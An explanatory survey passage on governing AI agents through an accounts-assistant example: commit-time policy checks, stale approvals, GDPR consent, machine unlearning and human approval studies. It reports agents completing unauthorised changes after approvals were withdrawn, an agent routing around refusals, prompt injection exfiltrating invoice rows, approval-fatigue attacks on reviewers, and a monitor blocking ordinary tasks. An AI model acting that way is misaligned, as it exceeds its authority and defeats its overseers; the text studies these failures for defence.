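The simplest remedy is a global lock, which lets only one action at a time go from check to commit. It is safe, but unrelated work has to wait. Peng and Wu's prototype, MasuGate, locks only the facts that a rule reads or an action changes. The service that holds the data declares a named scope for each of these facts. Payments A and B both involve the firm's daily total, so B waits for A, and the check on B then reads a total of €1,900. A payment from another budget can go ahead in the meantime.

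In one test, 256 transfers competed for a budget with room for 50. With no coordination, about 79 went through. Cedar, an existing policy engine that received the budget total as part of each request, let through about 81. MasuGate and the global lock each allowed exactly 50.

When actions added no delay of their own, MasuGate handled 87 per cent as many per second as the global lock. When each action took 10 milliseconds, MasuGate was faster, handling 86.4 actions per second compared with 52.7 for the global lock.

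Peng and Wu also simulated 256 purchases with shared budgets and stock, using scripts in place of language models. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit completed 71.6 purchases on average, 12.6 of them on stale permissions. Its built-in guard on daily agent costs worked, but its separate checks on team budgets and stock went out of date before the purchases took effect. MasuGate completed 70.6, none on stale permissions. The researchers deliberately concentrated half the demand on a few teams and items, so the simulation shows that the failure can happen but not how often it would happen at real firms.

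The guarantee covers only changes that pass through MasuGate. If a clerk pays a supplier through the bank's website, the recorded total will be wrong. The bank is also outside the firm's database, so the firm can't pay and update its total in a single step. Peng and Wu suggest reserving the money, recording the intended payment and sending it with an identifier so that a repeated request doesn't pay twice. They leave this design to future work, although an accounts assistant would normally need it. *Matoi* (2026) adds that a system must settle unknown outcomes before it tries again. If the bank's reply gets lost, the firm must first find out whether the €200 left the account.

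### Approvals that go stale

Waiting for a person's approval lengthens the time between check and commit from milliseconds to hours. Suppose the firm has spent €1,700 and the assistant asks the finance director to approve a €250 payment, which would bring the total to €1,950. While she considers it, the firm spends another €200. Approving the payment would have been right when the assistant asked, but making it now would bring the total to €2,150.

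Checking the budget again after the director approves would stop the payment but waste her work. In Peng and Wu's tests, rechecking invalidated every pending approval because competing transfers had used up the budget during the wait. Their alternative reserves the €250 when the request goes to the director, so the competing €200 transfer fails immediately and her approval remains usable. With this method, every pending approval in the tests stayed valid.

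Reservations slowed other work when many teams were active. With 64 teams, 12.4 per cent of unrelated transfers finished within the one-second approval window with reservations, compared with 18.0 per cent under rechecking. With eight teams or fewer, all of them finished in time under either method.

Similar failures have occurred in real products. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about since-fixed flaws in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five cases, something changed between approval and execution. For example, one approved script was rewritten before it ran, and OpenClaw carried out a queued action after its owner had tightened the policy. In the other 12, nothing changed, but the product did something the approval did not cover, such as running a command with arguments that the approval screen had left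 out. Rechecking the state would not have prevented these 12 failures, so the check must also compare the approved action with the one about to happen.

Santos-Grueiro's remedy, commit-time authorisation, requires one complete and current justification for the exact change at the moment it takes effect. The justification must be complete because facts that are each valid can together imply an approval that nobody gave. Suppose the director approves version 7 of an invoice. The supplier then sends version 8, which she approves and later rejects. A service that checks separately that a live approval exists and that version 8 is the current invoice would pay version 8, although the only live approval is for version 7. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) also limits each approval to one use, so it can't authorise two payments.

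Telling the agent about the rule is a poor substitute for this check. Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks in which an approval, or a condition behind it, changed partway through. The prompt said that a change was allowed only while both still held. Without a notice that this had happened, GPT-5.6 Sol completed an unauthorised change in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. With a timely notice, the counts fell to one and zero. Some failures were unavoidable because the models couldn't see that an approval had been withdrawn. But in 14 of the 36 runs, the model's tools could have revealed the problem, and GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in eight of those and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in nine. Enforcing the rule at the moment of commit blocked every unauthorised change, which was guaranteed because the service applied the same rule that was used for scoring.

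### Rules that read learned values

The policy function is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same verdict. But an input can be something the system has learned. Suppose the firm blocks payments to any supplier with a risk score above 80, and the assistant's adapter produces the scores. A supplier scores 84 on Friday, so the rule blocks payment of its invoice. After the weekly update the supplier scores 76, and on Monday the same invoice goes through, although nobody has edited the rule.

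Rules of this form already appear in proposals. One of Peng and Wu's sample policies denies a transfer when the requester's risk score exceeds 80. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026), a design from the software company SuperAgentX AI, lets rules use confidence scores from a language model that looks for attacks. Comparing a score with a threshold is exact, but the verdict can change if the model that supplies the score rates the same input differently.

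The safeguards described so far would miss the change. Locks and rechecks ensure that a score is current, and Monday's 76 is current. MasuGate's log would show the score behind each decision, but not whether the drop was justified. Progent's solver looks for tool calls that an edited policy would newly allow, but here no policy was edited. Version counters that expire old permissions after learning are a partial answer at best. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) warns that an unchanged counter does not show that a particular approval still holds.

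A score that can unlock payments therefore needs as much protection as the rule that uses it. MasuGate's guarantee already depends on this, because MasuGate treats agents as untrusted and the services that supply its facts as trusted. An assistant that scores its own suppliers would be both an untrusted agent and a trusted source of facts. The firm could take its scores from a separate model with fixed weights, but that model would be slow to detect a supplier that had recently turned fraudulent. Alternatively, the firm could keep the learned scores and have a person review every supplier whose score drops below 80 after an update.

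### Authority over the rules

Raising the assistant's daily limit from €2,000 to €3,000 changes its authority, and permission to raise the limit is at least as powerful as permission to exceed the old one. An assistant allowed to change the limit could raise it, pay out €2,900 and then restore it, while following the rules in force at each step.

The guarantee in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* does not cover policies that permit changes to themselves. The right to edit a policy then has to come from outside it, and the obvious holder is someone who does not make payments, such as the finance director. Her authority comes from the firm, which is the principal, and no rule inside the software can supply it.

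Peng and Wu make rules easier to edit by keeping them separate from the code that moves money. Five sample changes required editing 18 lines of policy and 4 lines of trusted code, compared with 22 lines of trusted code when the rules were written into the payment code. The separation helps reviewers but makes the policy file a more attractive target, and the prototype has no digital signatures to show who issued a policy. Kaptein and colleagues want every log entry to record the version of the rules in force. Such a log would reveal the trick with the €3,000 limit afterwards but would not prevent it.

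A policy can also change while an agent is in the middle of a task. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) reports 240 trials in which the policy changed after an agent had read it. Agents that used their saved copy took a forbidden action in 120 trials, and they never took the authorised action in the 120 trials where the new policy authorised one. Rereading the policy before acting fixed all but one of the errors. Adding a version check blocked wrong actions but could also hold back authorised ones.

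### Incomplete rules, false blocks and conflicts

*NOMOS* (2026) describes a compiler that turns written policies into checks on tool calls. It warns that because these checks apply no judgement, they enforce any defects in the policy exactly as written. If the daily limit counts only payments in euros, the assistant can send any amount in dollars. Santos-Grueiro's guarantee likewise does not cover facts that the policy omits.

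One safeguard is to deny any action that no rule allows, so that a gap in the rules causes a refusal somebody will notice. This does not catch rules that are too permissive. For example, the limit on euros is too permissive if another rule allows all payments to approved suppliers. Kaptein and colleagues recommend first running a new rule in a mode that only flags violations, and comparing the flags with records of real work. Some policies cannot be worded exactly. For a rule against flattering the user, *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) accepts enforcement that works only some of the time.

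Strict rules also block legitimate work, but the evidence on how much is mixed. On AgentDojo's simulated tasks, the monitor in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* cut successful attacks from 14.1 to 0.9 per cent, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 83.7 to 62.5 per cent. On a set of airline customer-service tasks, the monitor raised average success across three models from 74.7 to 81.5 per cent, though one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, did slightly worse. The average probably rose because success on these tasks requires following the airline's rules, and the agent learned from each refusal what it had got wrong.

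Narrower checks can reduce false blocks. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, a counter that covered a whole service blocked nine harmless changes because something unrelated had changed. Checks tied to the facts each change depended on allowed all nine.

Rules can also contradict one another. One might allow payments to approved suppliers while another forbids payments to any supplier whose bank details changed this week. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* lets a denial override any permission. MasuGate reads its rules in order and applies the first that matches, so a rule that sends a payment to a person can pre-empt a later rule that would have denied it. Kaptein and colleagues combine the scores from all the rules:

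$$v = 1 - \prod_j (1 - \pi_j)$$

Ten rules that each score an action at 0.05 give a combined score of 0.40, which may be enough to block an action that no single rule would block. The formula also treats the rules as independent, so if the same new bank account triggers all ten, one suspicion is counted ten times. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that rules can combine to block an action, and say that the tools large organisations would need to detect such interactions do not yet exist.

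No method of combining verdicts helps when a rule conflicts with a duty. If a contract requires the firm to pay €400 today and only €300 of the limit remains, the payment service can refuse and leave the firm in breach, or someone with authority over the limit can raise it.

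## Consent and its withdrawal

The finance director can raise the payment limit because the money belongs to the firm, but the accounts assistant may also store facts about people outside the firm. For example, an employee might tell it that Anna, a supplier's bookkeeper, is on sick leave, so the supplier's invoices will arrive late. If the assistant saves this as a note, the firm's rules may allow the note and the director may approve it, but neither she nor the employee can consent to it on Anna's behalf.

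A preference is weaker than consent. Anna may not mind the firm knowing about her illness, and a good model might predict that, but she has not given permission until she expresses that preference. Someone who accepts terms of service agrees to a contract, usually as a whole and often without reading it.

The "consent screen" of a login protocol is different again. When the employee connects the assistant to his mailbox through OAuth, a protocol that lets one service use an account at another, a page lists the access the assistant is requesting and he clicks "Allow". The mail service then issues a token for reading the mail. His click delegates his own access but doesn't express the wishes of the hundreds of people who wrote to him. In Microsoft's login system, an administrator can click once on behalf of all employees, which Microsoft calls admin consent.

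### The conditions of valid consent

In their 1986 history of informed consent in medicine, Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp described consent as an autonomous authorisation, meaning that the person gives permission intentionally, with substantial understanding, and free of control by others.

European law similarly defines consent, in Article 4(11) of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous sign of a person's wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Article 7, *Conditions for consent*, requires the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, to be able to prove that the person consented. The request for consent must be in plain language and separate from other matters. The person may withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing. ISW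 Legal's guide to the article, also titled *Conditions for consent*, notes that pre-ticked boxes and bundled consent do not count.

A system that learns from its users makes every one of these conditions harder to meet. The philosopher Onora O'Neill observed that consent does not extend to implications the person is unaware of. A patient who agrees to an operation has not agreed to the parts of it that nobody told her about. Someone who lets a company use his chats "to improve our models" is in a similar position, but here the company cannot tell him what his agreement involves. Once training has mixed his chats with millions of others, no engineer can list which answers will change as a result.

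The company can still say which chats it uses, for which model, for how long, and whether staff read them. Regulators have asked for at least that much. Mondaq's *When AI Meets Children* describes a decision of 3 July 2026 in which the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, fined the chatbot company Character.AI, partly over its privacy notice. The notice said that user data "may be used to train and improve" the company's models, which the Garante found too vague. An Italian user could conclude that the company was already refining its live model on his conversations, when it had not yet begun doing so for European users. The Garante wanted the company to state plainly what it was doing, which did not require forecasting what the model would learn.

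Consent is harder to make specific, because a conversation about invoices might later help to train a model for credit scoring. Medical research partly solves this problem with broad consent, in which tissue donors agree to studies not yet designed, on condition that an ethics committee reviews each one. A recital to the GDPR accepts something similar for areas of scientific research that follow recognised ethical standards. Most product improvement has no such committee. A company could instead ask for consent to each new use, but people who see such requests every week soon click without reading.

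Whether consent is freely given depends on what the user loses by refusing. Article 7(4) of the GDPR requires regulators to take "utmost account" of whether a service is conditional on consent to processing that the service does not need. An assistant cannot remember a user's suppliers without storing facts about them, so a user who refuses memory loses only what memory provides. But the company does not need to train its next model on a user's chats to answer him today, so if it shuts him out for refusing that training, any consent he gives is suspect.

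### When European law requires consent

Many companies train on user data without asking for consent, and this can be lawful. Consent is one of six legal bases in the GDPR. The leading guidance on how they apply to AI is the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024); the EDPB, or European Data Protection Board, brings together the national regulators. It puts no basis above the others. For training, the usual alternative to consent is legitimate interest, which has three cumulative conditions:

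- The controller or a third party pursues an interest that is lawful, precisely stated and real.
- The processing is necessary for that interest, with no less intrusive way to achieve it.
- The interests and rights of the people concerned do not override it.

Suppose the vendor of the accounts assistant wants to train on customers' corrections so that its model misreads fewer invoices. That aim is precise enough for the first condition, but "improving our product" may not be, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild in *Can Legitimate Interest Be Used To Train AI Models Under The GDPR?* (2026). The vendor would struggle to meet the second condition if the model would learn just as well from invoices with the names removed. The third depends heavily on what people could reasonably expect, and the EDPB warns that mentioning the training in a privacy policy does not by itself create that expectation.

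Courts and regulators have accepted the legitimate interest argument in some cases and doubted it in others. The EDPB cites a 2023 ruling on Meta in which the EU's Court of Justice would not rule out product improvement as a legitimate interest. The court doubted that this interest could outweigh users' rights, because Meta's processing was extensive and users could not reasonably expect it. In May 2025, however, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused in urgent proceedings to stop Meta from training AI on public posts by its adult users.

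A controller that relies on consent as its legal basis must leave a person's data out of training unless she agrees, whereas one that relies on legitimate interest can include it unless she objects on grounds relating to her own situation. Even then, the controller can override her objection if it shows compelling reasons. The EDPB suggests that companies offer an unconditional opt-out before training starts, though the law doesn't require this. People must also be able to use the opt-out in practice. After Meta announced its training plans in May 2024, the Irish regulator found confusion about the notices and difficulties with the objection form, according to Legal 500's *The Data Protection Commission’s 2026 AI Insight Report* (2026).

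Consent becomes necessary when no other legal basis fits. Processing sensitive data, such as facts about health, religion or sexuality, requires an exception as well as a legal basis, and for a private conversation the most obvious exception is explicit consent. The Court of Justice has held that when a controller collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the ban on processing sensitive data applies to the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive. People tell assistants about their illnesses, so a provider that trains on raw chats can hardly avoid this problem. Yet the law firm Fox Rothschild advises that opt-in consent is often not a viable basis for training.

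The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), a press release of 21 October, announced the member states' position on a package that may soon amend the GDPR. A new Article 88 bis would state that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. The privacy group noyb objects in *AI* that companies would no longer need to ask anyone for consent and that their profits would typically override users' rights.

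European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut*, which analyses the draft of 2 October, gives a narrower reading. The three conditions would formally remain, but the legislature would have answered part of the first in advance for a whole technology, and that could influence how the other two are assessed. This is a more convincing reading of the text, since companies already need no consent when they can rely on legitimate interest. The practical effect could still be close to what noyb fears if regulators treat the legislature's answer as settling the rest. The change was not yet law in October. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, talks could begin only once the European Parliament had agreed its own position.

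### Defaults

When silence counts as consent, the default setting determines what happens to the data of users who never change it. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking users of its consumer plans whether it could train on their chats, using a pop-up with the permission switch already on. It would keep chats for five years if the user left the switch on, and for 30 days otherwise. OpenAI also trained on consumer ChatGPT conversations at that time unless the user turned a setting off. Both companies excluded business customers' data by default. ChatGPT's memory had a separate switch, so users could refuse training and still have the assistant remember them.

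Those were the terms in 2025, and companies revise them often. A setting that is on by default cannot record a clear affirmative action, so in Europe companies have to rely on legitimate interest instead.

### A bystander in the conversation

Anna never used the accounts assistant, saw no pop-up and has no settings menu. If the employee had mentioned Anna's illness to a chatbot at home, the GDPR's exemption for household activity would have covered him, but not the chatbot's provider. The exemption does not apply at work, where the firm is the controller.

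The firm has a legitimate interest in knowing that invoices will be late, but it doesn't need to know why. A note reading "invoices from this supplier delayed until April" gives the firm what it needs without mentioning Anna's name or her health, which largely removes the question of her consent. This approach works for many bystanders because the useful part of a remark is often separate from the personal part. It fails when the person is the subject, as when a user asks for advice about his sister's depression.

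The GDPR also obliges controllers to inform people whose data they obtained from someone else. It makes an exception where this would take disproportionate effort, but the EDPB reads that exception strictly. It would be absurd for an assistant to write to every person its users mentioned, and doing so would sometimes reveal a conversation to the person it was about. Leaving names out of memory by default is more workable.

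The proposed Article 88 bis directly affects bystanders because, as European Law Blog notes, "operation" covers the prompts people type and any third parties' data in them. The package would also relax the ban on using sensitive data for AI, but a recital excludes data that people supply to a system in use, so the relaxation would not cover the original note about Anna's illness.

### A shared workplace memory

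Suppose Tom, who approves invoices, tells the assistant that he leaves early on Fridays to collect his son. The assistant saves this to a memory shared by the whole department and uses it to send urgent invoices to someone else. Weeks later, a manager asks which staff are hardest to reach, and the assistant names Tom.

The firm cannot easily fix this by asking Tom to consent. The EDPB concluded in its 2020 guidelines that consent is the wrong legal basis for most data processing at work, because an employee can rarely refuse an employer without fearing consequences. The firm therefore needs another legal basis and has to limit what the note can do.

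*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, separates permission to store an item from permission for it to influence a later decision, which it calls activation authority. Tom's note could have activation authority for scheduling but not for appraisal. An enforcement point would then withhold the note from the manager's query, although a component would still have to classify the query correctly.

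In shared memory, it is also easy to confuse who wrote a note with whom it is about. Tom may have typed hundreds of notes about currencies and delivery dates. He has no general claim to take these with him when he leaves the firm, because only the record that he wrote them is about him. His colleague's note that "Tom always approves without checking" is about him, although he did not write it.

### A correction that reaches every customer

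One of the vendor's customers tells the assistant that the figure in the top right corner of an invoice is a delivery reference, not the amount due. The vendor adds the correction to the training data for an adapter that it sends to all its customers. The correction may be right for that customer's suppliers but wrong for another customer's, and the second customer's assistant would then start paying the wrong amounts.

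For adaptive models, the EDPB considers it relevant whether a person's data only tailors the service for her or changes it for all customers. People generally expect tailoring more than changes for everyone. But the test concerns the person who supplied the data. The customer that now pays wrong sums supplied no data, and data protection law gives it no say in what the vendor learned elsewhere.

If every customer had to consent to every update, any one of them could block an update for the others. A vendor could let customers stay on the old adapter for a while, but would then have to maintain several versions. Either way, the first customer's consent covers only the use of its own information, and whether the lesson is good enough for everybody has to be decided separately, as part of approving the update.

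Vendors often rely on a contract clause that lets them use "aggregated or anonymised" customer data to improve their products. Mondaq's *Privacy Corner* explains that the EDPB's draft guidelines of July 2026 would weaken that clause. If a vendor handles data on a customer's instructions and the customer can still identify the people in it, the data would remain personal data for the vendor too.

### Following a withdrawal through the layers

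Suppose Anna agreed to the note about her illness and now withdraws her consent. The European Commission's *What if somebody withdraws their consent* advises that the organisation must stop processing the data and delete it, unless another legal ground applies. The firm may keep the supplier's invoices because accounting law requires it to. What happens to the rest of the data it holds depends on how far the note has spread.

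| What the firm now holds | How it arose | What removal takes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The note about Anna's illness | The employee's message | Deleting the note and the message behind it |
| A monthly summary of late suppliers | Anna's note and eleven others | Writing it again from the other eleven |
| A rule not to query this supplier's late invoices | The assistant's inference from the note | Finding the rule, then deleting or rejustifying it |
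| The weekly adapter | Training on the month's notes and chats | Retraining, or an attempt at unlearning |

Products have sometimes left users to delete the same information in more than one place. According to OpenAI's 2025 guidance, deleting a ChatGPT conversation did not delete memories saved from it, so a user had to delete both. If a firm deletes a saved memory but keeps the chat log, the assistant may extract the same memory again when it next processes the log.

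For the lower rows, the firm needs a record of descent, which lists the sources of each summary, rule and training set. It cannot just remove Anna's information from a merged summary, because summarising discards the boundaries between sources. It has to rebuild the summary from the other eleven notes, so it must keep them, which conflicts with the advice to store as little as possible. The rule is hard to find by searching because it mentions neither Anna nor illness.

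Chen and colleagues point out that one successful path is enough to prove an attack, while a claim of recovery has to cover every place where the influence could become active again. They found little evidence on repairing the descendants of a stored item, or on what happens when a system resumes learning after a repair. Most of the work they reviewed tests whether a defence blocks the immediate event.

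According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, quick updates to an adapter can preserve an experience's effect on behaviour after the evidence has left the prompt. This training leaves no visible trace of the experience, so the assistant could still treat this supplier differently after the firm had deleted every note.

### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of particular training data from a model without training it again from the beginning. Let *D* be the full training data, *F* the part to forget, *A* the training procedure and *U* the unlearning procedure. Unlearning is exact if

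$$U(A(D), D, F) \;\overset{d}{=}\; A(D \setminus F)$$

where the sign in the middle means that both sides produce the same models with the same probabilities. Training involves chance, so the two sides need not match weight for weight. What matters is that nobody could tell from the result whether Anna's note had ever been in the data.

Retraining without the note meets this standard by definition, but the amount of computation needed depends on how the training was arranged. If each weekly adapter starts from the previous one and Anna's note entered in week 10, removing it in week 30 means redoing 21 updates. In 2021 Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed splitting the data into shards, training a separate model on each and combining the models' votes. With 20 equal shards, deleting one record requires retraining on about 5 per cent of the data. However, each model sees less data, which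 can reduce accuracy. The saving also shrinks if summaries in other shards contain information from the record.

Large language models are rarely trained in shards, so developers turn to approximate methods, which adjust the finished weights until the model stops producing the unwanted information. It is hard to tell whether these methods remove the information or only hide it. To test this, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger applied unlearning methods to a set of facts in 2024. An attacker then retrained the model on some of those facts, and the researchers asked it about the rest, which nobody could guess from the first group. If the information had gone, the retraining should not have helped. For facts learned in the original training, the attacker recovered 88 per cent of the accuracy the model had before unlearning.

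Zora Che, Stephen Casper and colleagues reached a similar result in 2025, when they attacked models from which developers had tried to remove hazardous knowledge of biology. As few as 16 steps of further training could undo leading unlearning methods. Both experiments concern knowledge spread over many documents. A single remark about a bookkeeper may leave a much fainter trace, or none that anyone can extract, so the figures do not measure how often a withdrawn record would survive. Still, the experiments show that a model's failure to reproduce information when prompted is poor evidence that the information has been removed.

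Keeping a model's weights private to stop outsiders retraining it is not enough to meet the EDPB's test for anonymity. The test counts all means reasonably likely to be used by the controller as well as by others, and the vendor has the weights. Passing tests against known attacks is evidence only of resistance to those attacks. The EDPB does list unlearning among the measures that can reduce the impact on people, but this is a lower standard than proof that the data has gone.

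### Whether consent to training can be revocable

These results support an argument that nobody can validly consent to having a large model trained on their data, because valid consent must be revocable and nobody can reliably remove a person's influence from such a model's weights.

The usual legal reply is that withdrawing consent affects only future processing. Under Article 7(3) of the GDPR, withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful, and finished training counts as earlier processing. Anthropic's 2025 terms took the same approach. Turning the training setting off kept a user's chats out of future training runs, but not out of runs already under way or models already finished.

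The effect of withdrawing consent on a trained model depends on whether the person's data can still be extracted from it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) holds that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, in a form from which someone may be able to extract it. If so, the company processes that data every time it runs the model, and the withdrawal was meant to stop this future processing. If nobody can extract the data by reasonable means, the model is anonymous and the GDPR no longer applies to running it. It is hard to establish whether any one person's data can be extracted.

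Another reply is that consent to something irreversible can still be valid, as a kidney donor's is, because she understood that the operation was final and could withdraw until it began. Similarly, a person might consent to training if the company told her plainly that it was irreversible and gave her time to change her mind. The EDPB recommends such an interval between collecting the data and using it, but a five-hour update cycle like Cursor's leaves almost no time for one. The analogy also holds only if people roughly know the consequences when they consent, and a user knows far less about what a model will do with his conversations than a donor knows about life with one kidney.

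If the training itself was unlawful, regulators may order a company to erase the dataset or the whole model, if that is proportionate. One person's withdrawal will seldom justify destroying a model that millions of others use, so in practice the right to withdraw is stronger before training than after it. Keeping new information in memory until it proves stable, as Abbas and colleagues advise, would give people more time to withdraw. If a vendor also stripped names and illnesses from the notes before each weekly update, its adapter would contain nothing of Anna's to unlearn.

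## Human approval

Removing Anna's details from the notes protects her, but someone at the firm must still decide whether the assistant may install the new adapter. Someone may also have to decide whether it may pay an unusual invoice. Suppose both decisions fall to the finance director. The argument for relying on her approval has four premises:

- She sees what will change.
- She can judge whether the change is acceptable.
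- She is free to refuse it.
- The system carries out the change she approved and no other.

If any of these assumptions is false, the firm has a record of her click but little assurance about the change. Most of the evidence about them comes from coding agents, which ask for permission so often that researchers can study thousands of decisions.

### What the person sees

When a coding agent requests approval, it usually shows the command it wants to run. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, give the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code setup.py contains.

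The researchers collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, 158 of which describe confirmed harm. Missing or uninformed review by the user contributed in 105 reports. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, often to avoid hundreds of approval requests per session. In 31, the approval request did not show what the command would do. A few reports fall into both groups. People seldom publish a report when they refuse a bad command and nothing happens, so the collection shows ways approval fails but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

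An approval request can also describe the next step accurately and still mislead. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the individual invoice rows into a file called report.csv. Later the agent asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has already approved this recipient and the file name looks harmless, so she has no reason to refuse unless she knows how the agent made the file.

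### Whether people notice a dangerous request

The largest set of figures comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced in August that an automated reviewer would replace most permission requests in the company's coding agent. Anthropic sells the agent, and customers can leave it running longer if it interrupts them less, so the company has an interest in showing that people review these requests badly.

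Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of permission requests but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many people click without reading. The rate alone doesn't show this, because most requests are probably safe and a careful reviewer would approve those too. The comparison with plans doesn't show it either, because a user may reject a safe plan if she wants the work done differently.

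More informative evidence comes from an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on a coding task. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it, while the automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89 per cent). Testers who met the command early in a session refused it about 17 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

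The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no project of their own at risk. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation was about how they handled permission requests. A developer whose own work is at risk may read more carefully, so 13.6 per cent is not an estimate of how often developers stop dangerous commands. The experiment does show that professionals can overlook an obviously dangerous command when they have no stake in the result. An employee who approves requests about other people's files may have similarly little at stake.

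Fatigue explains only part of the failure, since about five in six testers approved the command even early in a session. It is also unclear whether fatigue caused the decline. Anthropic does not say whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point, and the testers who got through 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start.

Many software practitioners say they do not read every permission request carefully. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skim them and 20.6 per cent said they approve by default. About three-quarters said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Focusing on these requests is a sensible way to save effort,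 but it works only if dangerous requests look different from routine ones.

### Reviewers with limited attention

If attention runs out, asking about more actions can let more harm through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer whose chance of catching a dangerous action at the *ℓ*-th review is

$$r(\ell) = \max\left(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\,\max(0,\ \ell - C)\right)$$

where *C* is the number of reviews she can do before she tires. With *C* = 25, she catches everything up to the 25th review, 60 per cent at the 45th and 20 per cent from the 65th onwards. Turan applied this curve to 125 agent actions that an AI model had scored for risk. Sending the riskiest 64 per cent to the reviewer let through 42 per cent of the dangerous actions. Sending all of them let through 57 per cent, because the harmless requests used up her attention.

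An attacker could exploit this by making the agent submit many harmless requests before the harmful one. In the simulation, when the system referred 88 per cent of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless requests were enough to give the harmful one a 40 per cent chance of approval. When the system referred only 26 per cent, the attack needed about 100 harmless requests to succeed.

The study had no human participants, and its result follows from the curve shape that Turan assumed. The model also assumes that the reviewer is perfect at the start, while Anthropic's testers caught about one in six dangerous commands when they were freshest. Sending fewer requests to reviewers like them would help much less than it does in the model.

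### Rules written in advance

People might decide better if they set rules calmly beforehand. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this on 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

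One group answered an approval request for every action. For the second group, an AI model allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the person. The third group wrote four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Asked every time | Automated review | Own rules |
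| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach requests approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who answered every request (95 per cent interval: 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with automated review (3.2 to 25.8), but this difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The time estimates were too uncertain to establish that writing rules saved time.

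Assignment was random at first, but all later recruits joined the group that wrote rules. These recruits do not explain the result, because the gaps were larger among the 94 people assigned at random, at 25.0 points (9.8 to 40.2) and 19.0 points (4.4 to 33.5). However, only 16 of those 94 had written rules.

The rules had little effect because 114 of the 140 that people wrote were "ask" rules, which leave the decision until a request comes. People then approved most of the requests, including 133 of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead in this group.

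Yan attributes the popularity of "ask" to categories that were too broad. The spending category covered both the taxi the user had requested and the lounge pass she had not, so "allow" would permit too much and "never" would block useful work. But 23 of the 35 people also chose "ask" for private information, where both actions were overreach. Yan suggests that they wanted to keep the choice open because they didn't know what the assistant might need. The study did not collect people's reasons, so this remains an interpretation.

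Approving an action outside the assigned task is not always a mistake. Nearly everyone who received a request to call the airport and confirm the flight approved it, and many may have liked the idea. A user can extend her own assistant's task, but an employee who approves something outside the task may be spending the firm's money without authority. People in all three groups reported feeling firmly in control, so that feeling does not show how much overreach they stopped.

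### Whether people can refuse

Refusing a request stops the work, and the reviewer is often the person who needs it finished. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said that with a delivery due in three hours he would not read anything. Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of a fast tool. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends that nobody who benefits from an agent's output should also approve it. At the firm, this would prevent a manager whose bonus depends on how fast the department pays invoices from approving the agent's work. The paper also recommends dropping productivity targets that penalise careful review.

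A refusal may also cover less than the person intended. One interviewee turned down several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and continued another way. He could not tell whether the new approach was consistent with his refusals. If the finance director refuses a payment of €450, the assistant might submit two payments of €225, unless her refusal also covers other ways to pay the same invoice. Salerno and colleagues want tools to let people choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach.

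### Whether the system does what the person approved

The flaws Santos-Grueiro collected show that real agent products have not always met this condition. Hossain and colleagues bind each approval to an exact action. They fill in the tool, file and recipient shown on the screen from a trusted record of the agent's calls, and check again if any of these changes after the review.

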